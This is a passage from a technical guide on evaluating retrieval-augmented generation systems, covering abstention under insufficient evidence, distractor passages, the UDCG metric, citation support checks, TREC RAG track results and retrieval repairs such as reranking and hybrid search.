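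The altered passages are sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because they give a plausible answer, so this test doesn't measure the effect of missing evidence. Setiawan agrees that a sufficiency check can't catch them. Comparing each answer with what the model would say without passages cut the rate to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions answered with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The models' memory is a poor check here, because without passages they answered only 12% of the altered questions correctly.

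Small changes in the conversation can also have a large effect on how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention by 31.9 percentage points. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41.3 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it couldn't confirm the claim. An abstention rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and it needs to be measured again when the prompt changes.

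### From 10.2% to 66.1% wrong answers

Chen and colleagues cite a result from Joren's team in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context, but they don't name the model. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who co-wrote the original study, identify it as Gemma in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The study used Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model released in June 2024, so the figure shouldn't stand for generators in general.

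The comparison also has a weakness. Joren's team reports results without context for all questions, but results with insufficient context only for the questions whose passages fell short. Those questions may be harder, which would account for part of the rise. On the smaller set that people had labelled by hand, the same model gave wrong answers to 34.6% of the questions with insufficient context:

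| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

With only 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient cases, these percentages are rough.

Joren and colleagues conclude that adding passages makes models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. Some of that drop is appropriate, because the passages made some of the questions answerable. *DeclineCraft*, which counts only questions that a model should not be able to answer from either the passages or its training, found the opposite. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, correct abstention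 averaged 17.1% without retrieval, compared with the 56.4% mentioned earlier for a single search.

The two results can both hold because whether weak passages are worse than none depends partly on what the generator does without passages. Gemma 2 presumably made few errors without context because it mostly abstained, so passages could only make it answer more often. The models in *DeclineCraft* mostly guessed or denied the question's premise when they had no passages, which left more room for improvement.

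### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

The newest models can abstain much more reliably, at least in some settings. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that use tools to answer questions about satellite images, and lets them answer "insufficient evidence". On 12 questions where that was the correct answer, each asked three times, ten models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 5.

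Some of the strongest models made the opposite mistake and declined too often. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra also chose "insufficient evidence" in 29.7%, 38.8% and 42.9% of runs on recognition questions, where that answer was wrong, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions all three times, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the images contained enough evidence for at least those 12. This task differs from text retrieval because the evidence was in images, and the models could choose whether to look at it rather than finding it in the prompt.

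Do Rosario and colleagues used 1,000 questions to test text retrieval in three commercial products, each searching the same 1,000 documents. The documents lacked the answer to 18 of the questions. Each product got these 18 questions three times, for 54 trials per product. OpenAI's product, with GPT-5.4, answered in 12 trials and was wrong in 6. Google's, with Gemini 3 Flash, answered in 53 and was wrong in 20. CustomGPT.ai's, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered in 9 and was wrong in 3.

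The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample. They also turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Still, the difference between Google's product and the other two is too large to be chance. The usual measure, accuracy on the questions a product answers, doesn't show this difference because all three scored 97% to 98%. The prompts don't explain the difference either, since the OpenAI and Google products were both told to decline when the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's was not.

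*DeclineCraft* found no significant link between correct abstention and either model size or release date among its 27 models, although larger models answered more accurately. Training one 3-billion-parameter model specifically to abstain raised its correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information. Its explanation is that a model may notice while reasoning that something is missing and still answer. The questions did not include retrieved passages, so the rates don't apply directly to RAG.

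Stronger models have therefore narrowed the gap, but unevenly. Models from the same year differ so much that a newer version still has to be tested. The test has to include answerable questions to show whether the model now refuses too often.

### Whether the generator is more at fault than the retriever

One can argue that these errors are mainly the generator's fault. A person who received the director passage and the award passage would not answer "2019". Better retrieval can't fix errors that occur even with good evidence. In the hand-labelled set above, models gave wrong answers to 3.2% to 25.4% of questions despite sufficient context. In Yeh and Li's test, Gemma 3 answered 27.8% of the hard questions wrongly despite having a relevant passage. In *DeclineCraft*, the search returned the target passage for 91.0% of answerable questions, but average accuracy was 68.5%. Even if every question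 without its target failed, at least 22 points of the lost accuracy came from questions with the target in the prompt.

The evidence against the retriever comes from experiments that keep the generator fixed and change only the passages. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, by Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, describes the cleanest one. The researchers retrieved 25 passages per question and used two methods to select five of them. Both methods put passages containing the answer first. One then filled the remaining places by retrieval score, and the other with the least distracting passages.

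With the less distracting passages, correct answers rose by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but wrong answers fell by roughly half. Llama 70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because the model abstained more. No working system could choose passages this well, because the selection relied on knowing which ones contained the answer. But the result shows that many wrong answers depend on which useless passages accompany the evidence or replace it. The table study described earlier supports this, since answer scores fell by more than half when retrieved tables replaced the right one.

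The two sides are mostly explaining different errors. If the evidence is missing, the system can't give a supported answer because of the retriever, and the generator determines whether the user gets a wrong answer or an abstention. If the evidence is present and the answer is still wrong, the generator caused the error, though a distracting passage may have contributed. Improving only the retriever doesn't prevent unsupported answers when the archive has no answer, while improving only the generator leads to more abstentions on questions the archive could have answered.

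### Why ranking scores miss the harm

Standard ranking measures can't distinguish misleading passages from harmless ones when neither contains the answer. nDCG, for example, gives relevant passages less weight the lower they rank, but scores every passage without the answer as zero.

Trappolini and colleagues gave six generators one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. Both sets get the same score on all the usual retrieval measures, but answer accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard distractors. For Qwen 7B, it fell from 87.8% to 78.7%.

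The discount for lower positions also suits people better than generators, because people read from the top and may stop early, while a generator processes the whole prompt. When the team moved the one relevant passage down a list of irrelevant ones, accuracy was highest when that passage was near the beginning or the end, while nDCG fell steadily.

Their alternative, called UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), starts with a utility for each passage. This is the probability that the generator answers when shown only that passage. It counts as positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't, so a useless passage has minus its distracting effect. If $H$ is the sum of the positive utilities among $k$ passages and $D$ is the sum of the distracting effects, then

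$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{H - \gamma D}{k}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The team sets $\gamma$ to 1/3, so harm counts a third as much as help.

Take the simpler question "When was Bong Joon-ho born?", which the birth passage answers alone. Suppose the generator answers with a probability of 0.9 when it sees that passage, 0.1 for a weak distractor and 0.9 for a hard one:

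| Five passages | Value inside σ | UDCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth passage first, then four weak distractors | 0.180 − 0.027 = 0.153 | 0.538 | 1 |
| Birth passage first, then four hard distractors | 0.180 − 0.240 = −0.060 | 0.485 | 1 |
| Five weak distractors | −0.033 | 0.492 | 0 |

UDCG separates the first two sets, which nDCG can't do. The scores are close to 0.5 because $\sigma$ compresses them, so they are useful for comparing sets but don't predict accuracy.

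In the last two rows, five weak distractors get a slightly higher UDCG score than the birth passage with four hard distractors. This is a problem because five weak distractors can't support an answer, while generators given one relevant passage and four hard distractors still answered 76% to 84% of questions correctly in the experiment above. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.2 would rank these sets more sensibly, but the right value depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

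To test UDCG, the team built ten sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by the generated answer, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the rank correlation with this order, averaged over the six generators, was 0.52 for nDCG and 0.61 for UDCG.

Subtracting for distractors accounts for less than a third of that gain. Counting relevant passages, without any discount for position, gives about 0.55. Weighting each relevant passage by how readily the generator uses it raises this to 0.58, and subtracting for distractors adds about 0.025 more.

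UDCG also scores each passage separately, which doesn't suit questions that need several. For the original *Parasite* question, neither the director passage nor the birth passage is enough alone, so both count as irrelevant. If the generator correctly abstains on each, the sufficient pair scores 0.5, the same as two harmless passages about something else. Trappolini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested questions of this kind, which need a check on the whole set of passages before UDCG is applied.

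### Measuring the effect on one's own system

Running the generator with no passages and with only the evidence, as recommended earlier, gives two baselines. The experiments above suggest three more runs of each test question, with the same generator and the same prompt as in real use:

1. with the evidence plus the highest-ranked passages that don't help
2. with only those unhelpful passages
3. with passages retrieved for an unrelated question

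An evaluation should count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because accuracy combines the last two. If wrong answers increase when the unhelpful passages are added to the evidence, the increase measures the effect of distraction. If the generator abstains when given the unrelated passages but answers when given the unhelpful ones, whether it answers probably depends on the subject of the passages rather than on whether they contain the answer.

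Measuring the distracting effect of a single passage takes more work because it requires the generator's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Without them, one can estimate the effect by asking the same question many times with the same passage and counting how often the generator abstains. The passages that most often lead to an answer are worth reading first, since they show what kind of text in that archive the generator mistakes for evidence.

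## Checking a finished answer against its sources

A correct answer can cite a passage that doesn't contain it. Counting right and wrong answers misses this fault, so a support check compares each claim with the passage cited for it:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact, and replace pronouns with names so that every claim makes sense alone.
2. Find the passage or passages cited for each claim.
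3. Judge from their text alone whether they state the claim or entail it.
4. Record the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncited.

For the third step, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting "according to the citation" before the claim and asking whether the sentence is still accurate.

Suppose a system answers the *Parasite* question as follows, with its citations in parentheses:

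> Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in Daegu in 1969 (director passage, award passage). He was 49 or 50 when the film won an award in 2019 (award passage, birth passage). It was his seventh feature film.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bong directed *Parasite* | supported | the director passage states it |
| Bong was born in 1969 | unsupported | neither cited passage gives his birth year |
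| Bong was born in Daegu | unsupported | no retrieved passage mentions Daegu |
| *Parasite* won an award in 2019 | supported | the award passage states it |
| Bong was 49 or 50 that year | supported | it follows from the birth and award passages together |
| *Parasite* was Bong's seventh feature film | uncited | the sentence has no citation |

All six claims are true, but the citations support only three. The award passage looks like a source for Bong's birth year because it is about the film and contains a year, but it doesn't mention him.

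Comparing each unsupported claim with the other retrieved passages also helps. The birth passage supports "1969", so the system had the evidence but cited the wrong passage. No retrieved passage supports "Daegu", which probably came from the generator's parametric knowledge.

The result for the claim that answers the question should be reported separately, because an average over all claims can hide it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which repeat the question or add little to it, but none for "three months", the part that answers the question.

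### Four properties of a cited answer

An answer can be correct, address the question, have citations that support it, and come from the passages it cites. These properties are easy to confuse because good answers have all of them. The next table shows answers to the *Parasite* question that lack one of the first three:

| Answer and citation | Correct | Addresses the question | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
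| "Bong was born in 1969", citing the award passage | yes | yes | no |
| "Bong directed *Parasite*", citing the director passage | yes | no | yes |
| "Bong was born in 1959", citing a page that misprints the year | no | yes | yes |

The fourth property, which Wallat and colleagues call citation faithfulness, can't be seen in the answer's text. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. A generator that learned in training that Bong was born in 1969 can produce the year without using the birth passage, then cite the passage because it gives the same year. The answer would look the same if the year had come from the passage.

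Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Others retrieve passages, write an answer without citations, and add the citations in a separate step. Even a generator that writes its citations along with the answer may pick them by matching words. If asked for the capital of Germany, for example, it may answer "Berlin" and cite a document on Berlin's nightlife.

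### Testing whether a citation came afterwards

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved documents. From each answer they took a short cited statement, usually two to four word pieces long, and added it to a document the model had not cited for that statement. Then they ran the question again with the altered document.

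The statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document for the statement 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A few stray words were therefore often enough to get a document cited, mostly when it already looked relevant to the question.

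Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. The 57% is the rate for documents they had altered, not for the model's ordinary citations. The added words also gave the model new text to read, so a citation to them doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The study tested one model from 2024, run at reduced numerical precision, and the researchers call their evidence limited.

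Changing the fact in the cited passage is a more direct test. If changing the birth passage from 1969 to 1959 also changes the answer to 1959, the passage influenced the answer. If the answer stays at 1969 and still cites the altered passage, the citation is unfaithful and now incorrect. If the answer stays at 1969 but no longer cites the passage, the result is harder to interpret, because the generator may have processed the passage but discarded the new date.

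For someone checking a single claim, support matters more than faithfulness, since a supporting passage is enough to verify the claim however the generator produced it. Faithfulness matters when the documents change, because a system that states a travel limit from memory and cites the handbook will seem reliable only until the handbook's limit changes.

### How TREC judges support

The largest public tests of whether cited passages support an answer come from TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its RAG track, teams submit answers with citations for each sentence. NIST's assessors read the sentence and the cited passage, then score the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

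With $w_i$ as the value for sentence $i$, an answer gets two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\text{sentences with a citation}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A sentence with no citation lowers recall but not precision, so the two scores can differ widely. In the 2025 results, the run grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which implies that roughly 40% of its sentences had no citation.

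To cover more questions on a limited budget, assessors judge only the first passage cited for each sentence. In the *Parasite* answer, the first two sentences would each get partial support and the third none, so precision would be 0.5 and recall 0.33. The assessor would miss that the award passage is a bad source for the birth year, because that passage is cited second in its sentence. The second sentence would lose half a point even though its two passages together fully support it. A team checking its own system can avoid both problems by judging each claim against all the passages cited for it.

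The rule may have lowered the scores of the system that Wu, Ko and colleagues describe in *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*. The system splits the question into parts, answers each from its own passages, merges the answers, and has a language model keep only passages that directly support each final sentence. NIST's assessors still gave the team's runs a recall of 0.22 to 0.28. A merged sentence often draws on several passages, so the first may support only part of it. But the automatic judge that TREC used in 2025 also gave these runs low scores compared with others, which suggests that a built-in check by a language model doesn't guarantee support.

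### How well automatic judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on answers from 45 submissions to the 2024 track. For 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from those topics. If each had chosen labels at random, in the proportions it actually used, they would have agreed on about 34%.

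GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It found no support in 18% of pairs, while they found none in 35%. Of the pairs GPT-4o rated as fully supported, the assessors agreed on about two thirds and found no support in 13%. Like retrievers, GPT-4o sometimes confused topic with evidence. One of its typical errors was to rate a passage as partial support when it shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it.

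On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because seeing the label may have influenced their choices.

The assessors also made mistakes. One sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor marked it as no support. Another assessor marked a passage as full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles. That passage covers her relationships, but the part quoted in the study doesn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes rely on what they already know about a topic.

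To see who was right more often, another person judged 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. Where the assessors had worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result shows that NIST's labels are imperfect, but one person's judgments can't settle whether GPT-4o or the assessors are better. This person also chose full support for half of the pairs, so leniency may explain some of the agreement with GPT-4o.

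GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more closely when they compared whole systems. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, which means they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. An automatic judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for deciding whether a particular claim is safe to publish.

Agreement between two language models is poor evidence that either is right. When Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1, it agreed with GPT-4o much more than with people. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge may favour answers from a model like itself. But related judges don't always agree. In one of the paper's tests, a citation judge built on Llama 3.1 had a correlation of only about 0.46 with scores from a newer Llama model, partly because the two combined their verdicts differently.

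A sensible compromise is to have people label a sample of the system's claims, count how often the automatic judge accepts claims they reject, and repeat this when the judge or the generator changes.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences and limited answers to 400 words. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report support scores for 17 of these requests. For 22 requests, they also report how many of the essential facts each answer fully stated. Assessors judged this by checking the answers against a list of facts drawn from relevant documents.

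| Run | Support recall, NIST assessors | Support recall, GPT-OSS 120B as judge | Essential facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| combined | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The answers from the run with the highest support score contained only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 runs that assessors scored fully by hand. The run's name suggests it used no language model to write its answers. If it mostly copied sentences from the passages, a high support score would be easy to get. The run whose answers contained the most essential facts had a support score of 0.36.

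Covering more of a request probably means combining sources and generalizing, which makes a sentence harder to support with one passage. But an answer can also be both incomplete and poorly supported. The run uema2lab_base stated 27% of the essential facts and had a support score below 0.1, both worse than "combined". Support scores should be reported with a measure of completeness, because a system can raise its support by saying less.

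As in 2024, the automatic judge gave higher scores than the human assessors but ranked the runs similarly. A score of "78% supported" from such a judge may therefore be well above what people would find.

For 2026, the track asked for reports of up to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives official results for the team's seven systems on essential facts and human preference, but not on support. The 2025 support scores are therefore still the most recent.

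Before submission, the team used an automatic grader to score its systems on six qualities, including citations. For the systems built on OpenAI's models, citations scored lowest, averaging 0.17 out of 2. Some of the grader's scores rest on very few judgements. The team also used language models to pick the better of two answers, but these comparisons missed problems that a separate support check found, so a system that wins them may still cite badly.

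Fixing citations can introduce new errors, so the support check should run on the final text. In one case, a reviewing step prompted a model to add a citation to the first sentence of a 922-word report. The model returned only that sentence, and the software accepted its 21 words as the complete report.

### Legal research tools and medical answers

In law and medicine, experts have run similar checks on more specialized questions. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested three commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The team fixed its plan in advance and wrote 202 questions. Some were about general legal research, a particular court or period, or simple facts, and others contained a false premise.

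People scored each answer for correctness and for whether valid sources supported its main claims. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

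Retrieval thus seems to have helped, but not enough to justify trusting an answer because it has citations. The rates come from 2024 products tested on deliberately difficult questions, so they don't estimate how often today's tools fail in ordinary use. The combined hallucination figure also doesn't separate false statements from true statements with bad citations, and these need different fixes.

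In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts scored each stage separately, which avoids this problem. For retrieval, they made 30,800 judgements of whether passages were relevant to the question. For selection, they made 26,032 judgements of whether the answers were grounded in relevant passages. They then compared the factual accuracy and completeness of the final answers with those of answers the same models gave without retrieval.

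The top passages were often irrelevant, and together they covered only 33% of the statements that a good answer had to contain. Coverage dropped by nearly 10% after selection, because the models often failed to use relevant passages they were given. The study concludes that RAG may not improve medical answers.

A support check on the finished answers would have missed most of this. It examines only the claims an answer makes, so it can't show that the passages lacked two thirds of the necessary statements. Scoring the stages separately shows that the largest loss came before the models wrote anything.

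### Wrong, outdated and missing sources

A claim can pass the support check because its source contains the same mistake. In a similar example from the legal study, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that standard, so anyone who compared the answer only with *Casey* would find it fully supported.

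The check also misses evidence that the search didn't return. Suppose an answer gives a contract's notice period as 30 days and cites the clause that sets it. If a later amendment changed the period to 60 days and the retriever missed it, the cited clause still supports the answer, but the answer is wrong. The test for sufficiency can miss this too, as with the outdated travel policy earlier.

To find these errors, a reviewer has to look beyond the cited passage. They can record each source's date, check whether a newer version has replaced it, and search for amendments, exceptions and contrary findings. This takes longer than comparing a sentence with a passage, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

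## Choosing a repair for the fault found

A repair that fixes one fault may do nothing for another. For example, a reranker can rank the right table above similar ones, but it can't supply a birth date that the search never returned.

| Fault | Test that shows it | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-responsive passages | The retriever reaches the right group but ranks siblings above the target | A reranker that judges answerability |
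| Evidence missed because of its wording | The target moves up once its names match the question's | Keyword search combined with embeddings |
| Repetitive passages | A needed passage appears once the copies are gone | Removing copies, then diversifying if too few distinct passages remain |
| Incomplete evidence | A fact on the list of requirements has no support | Adding lost context to the passages, or searching again for the missing fact |
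| Answered anyway | The generator answers from unhelpful passages alone | A sufficiency check before the generator, and a generator that abstains reliably |

Earlier sections explained when to diversify and how sufficiency scorers work. The other repairs change what the retriever finds or how it ranks the results.

### What a reranker can reach

A reranker can only reorder the passages it receives. Suppose the first search places the target passage in its top 100 for 70% of questions. Even a perfect reranker would fail on the other 30%. If a real reranker puts the target first in 80% of the lists that contain it, it succeeds on 56% of all questions (0.7 × 0.8). A perfect reranker would add 14 percentage points. Raising the first search's recall from 70% to 90% would add 16, as long as the reranker's 80% success rate stayed the same.

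When questions need two passages each, a reranker may be able to help fewer of them than average recall suggests, because the retrieved candidates can include one passage without the other. If every question needs two passages and the top 100 candidates contain 70% of all needed passages, a perfect reranker can complete the evidence for 40% to 70% of the questions, depending on how the missing passages are spread across them.

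It therefore makes sense to measure recall at the length of the candidate list before adding a reranker. If recall is low, the repair is to improve the first search or lengthen the list.

### Reranking for answerability

The reranker in the table study, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 cross-encoder, raised top-1 retrieval from 18.2% to 57.4% by reordering the ten tables that the embedding model ranked highest. Tian and colleagues paired it with an embedding model of the same size that starts from the same pretrained model, so the gain comes from processing the question and table together and from training for that task, not from extra parameters.

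The team also tried a 30-billion-parameter language model as the reranker. The target table came first for 53.6% of questions when the model evaluated each table separately, and for 45.0% when it ranked all ten in one prompt. The length of the prompt may explain the difference, since ten tables hold around 70,000 tokens.

A longer candidate list helps, but at a cost. These results are for the smallest embedding model with a reranker of the same size:

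| Tables reranked | Target ranked first |
|---|---|
| none | 18.2% |
| 3 | 27.3% |
| 5 | 29.7% |
| 10 | 35.9% |
| 20 | 41.6% |
| 50 | 45.9% |
| the full list | 50.7% |

The reranker runs once per table, over at least 6,500 tokens each time. Reranking 50 tables instead of 10 cost five times as much and added ten points. The 8-billion-parameter pair did better with ten tables than the small pair with the full list, so a stronger model on a short list may be the better use of money.

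Reranking ordinary passages takes much less time. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, a 2026 comparison of RAG designs, timed a pipeline with a 300-million-parameter reranker. Reranking took at most 2% of the response time and retrieval at most 5%, while calls to the language model took nearly all the rest.

Reranking may also let the generator work from fewer tables. When the generator received only the top table, its score was close to 0.755 times the share of questions for which that table was the target. With reranking, that share is 0.574. If the ratio still holds, the generator would score about 0.43 (0.574 × 0.755) from the top table alone, compared with 0.33 from five tables without reranking. This estimate applies only to questions that a single source can answer.

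A newer reranker isn't necessarily better. On the mixed collection that Levy and colleagues assembled, a small cross-encoder from 2019 outperformed all four recent rerankers they tried. A reranker also doesn't replace a sufficiency check, because the answerless passages that remain after reranking tend to be the more distracting ones.

### Fine-tuning the embedding model

A reranker adds computation to every question. Training the embedding model to recognise answerable sources would avoid this, so Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with each question's target as the positive and the target's siblings as hard negatives. They also tried ordinary training on TabFact and FeTaQA, two public table collections without sibling groups, and training on a mixture of both kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model ranked the right table first.

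| Training data | TCR-Bench | Real-TCR | TabFact | FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.2 | 7.8 | 41.4 | 32.5 |
| TCR-Bench | 49.3 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Real-TCR | 4.3 | 44.2 | – | – |
| TabFact and FeTaQA | 16.3 | 9.1 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| TCR-Bench, TabFact and FeTaQA | – | 11.7 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Training on TCR-Bench improved results on TCR-Bench but worsened them everywhere else. Even when the team picked the training run and stopping point that did best on Real-TCR, the result there was only 15.6%. Ordinary training improved general table search but left the choice between siblings about as poor as before. The mixed model that did best on Real-TCR, shown in the last row, gained little there and did worse on TabFact.

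Training on TCR-Bench raised the typical cosine distance between tables in the same group from 0.11 to 0.48. But it also raised the average distance between any two tables from 0.49 to 0.95, so most vectors ended up nearly at right angles to each other. The training separated tables within a group by pushing almost all tables apart, including those on related subjects that a general search needs to find together.

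Tian and colleagues conclude that answerability is learnable but hard to transfer, though the claim that it is learnable is less secure than it sounds. The 49.3% and 44.2% results come from the same questions the model trained on, since neither collection has a separate training set. The training settings also cut each table to 512 tokens, less than a tenth of a TCR-Bench table, so the row with the answer was probably missing from most of the training examples. The model may have memorized which opening rows go with which question.

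Fine-tuning seems reasonable for an archive with a few fixed forms and plenty of real questions about them. The test should use whole groups excluded from training, along with ordinary questions to catch any loss in general search. Changing the encoder also requires recomputing every stored vector.

### Training the retriever on what helps the generator

The retriever can be trained on whether a passage improved the generator's answer, rather than on whether the passage contains the answer. The tutorial by Zhang and colleagues lists several ways to measure the improvement. One can score the answer with and without the passage, compute how probable the passage makes the correct answer, or measure how much attention the generator gives to each passage. A stronger language model can also judge usefulness without needing reference answers.

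In the earlier comparison of four generators, Zhang and colleagues labelled passages by scoring answers with and without them, and the labels differed a good deal between generators. Of the 20 passages retrieved per TriviaQA question, an average of 2.30 were useful to Qwen3 8B and 1.37 to Llama 3.1 8B. Existing methods for judging usefulness mostly identified passages that help any model, and a model didn't always answer best with the passages it judged useful for itself.

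A retriever tuned to one generator may need retraining when the generator changes. For a system that will change generators, safer training labels are those that hold for generators in general, or those that mark whether a passage supports the answer.

The label also misses some usable evidence. A supporting passage is labelled useless if the generator can already answer without it, or if the passage helps only in combination with others. Labelling one passage at a time could therefore train the retriever not to retrieve either of the passages that the *Parasite* question needs. To account for such combinations, the tutorial recommends judging a passage's usefulness together with the other retrieved passages, which is harder to label and to optimize.

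### Matching words that embeddings miss

Keyword search can find an exact name or term that an encoder blurs, as it did for most of the LIMIT profiles. A hybrid search runs both methods and merges their results. Because BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, many systems use reciprocal rank fusion, which needs only the ranks:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + r_i(p)}$$

Here $r_i(p)$ is the passage's rank in list $i$, and a list that doesn't contain the passage adds nothing. The constant 60 is customary, and it favours passages that do moderately well in both lists. A passage that BM25 ranks first but the embedding search misses scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage at rank 50 in both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182. Fusion can therefore push down the passages that keyword search was added to find. Giving a reranker the top results of both searches, without fusing them first,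 avoids this, but the reranker then has a longer list to score.

An extra BM25 index adds little overhead, but it doesn't help when the right and wrong passages use the same words. In the table study, the best mix gave embeddings nine times the weight of BM25 and raised top-1 retrieval from 17.2% to 21.5%. The team picked that mix after trying several on the test questions, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

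Late interaction also compares individual word pieces, and can match pieces that are spelled differently. The strongest such model in the table study reached the right group for 76.6% of questions, compared with 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter embedding model. It then ranked the target first for only 17.2%, so it was no better than the embedding model at finding the answer. The main drawback is storage. A passage with 130 word pieces, at 128 numbers each, takes up 16,640 numbers in the index, about 22 times as many as a single vector of 768.

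Another option is to have a language model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that, since the draft may use the same vocabulary as the documents. Levy and colleagues found that this raised nDCG by 3.1% but doubled the time the first search took. For table retrieval, Tian and colleagues had a model invent an answer table for each question, and top-1 retrieval with the 8-billion-parameter encoder fell from 18.2% to 15.3%. The invented tables often had the wrong structure.

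### Putting the context back

When splitting has separated a passage from its company name, date or heading, the repair is to add that information to the passage before computing its embedding. Adding titles and headings takes almost no extra work. Adding a description written by a language model requires one call per passage, repeated whenever the document changes, but no extra calls when a question arrives.

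The added text has to contain what distinguishes the passage from its siblings. For example, "Supplier deliveries by order" fits dozens of tables, but adding "third quarter of 2023" narrows the match to one. Tian and colleagues had a language model describe each table's theme, columns and values, and indexed the description with the table. The 8-billion-parameter encoder then found the right group more often (74.2%, up from 67.0%) but the target table less often (15.3%, down from 18.2%), presumably because its siblings got similar descriptions.

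In experiments by Levy and colleagues, the benefit of adding context to passages, as prefixes do, also depended significantly on the embedding model. They suggest that stronger embedding models can take in the added context without losing the original passage. A more elaborate enrichment, a graph of the entities in the documents, roughly doubled response time and made no measurable difference to nDCG.

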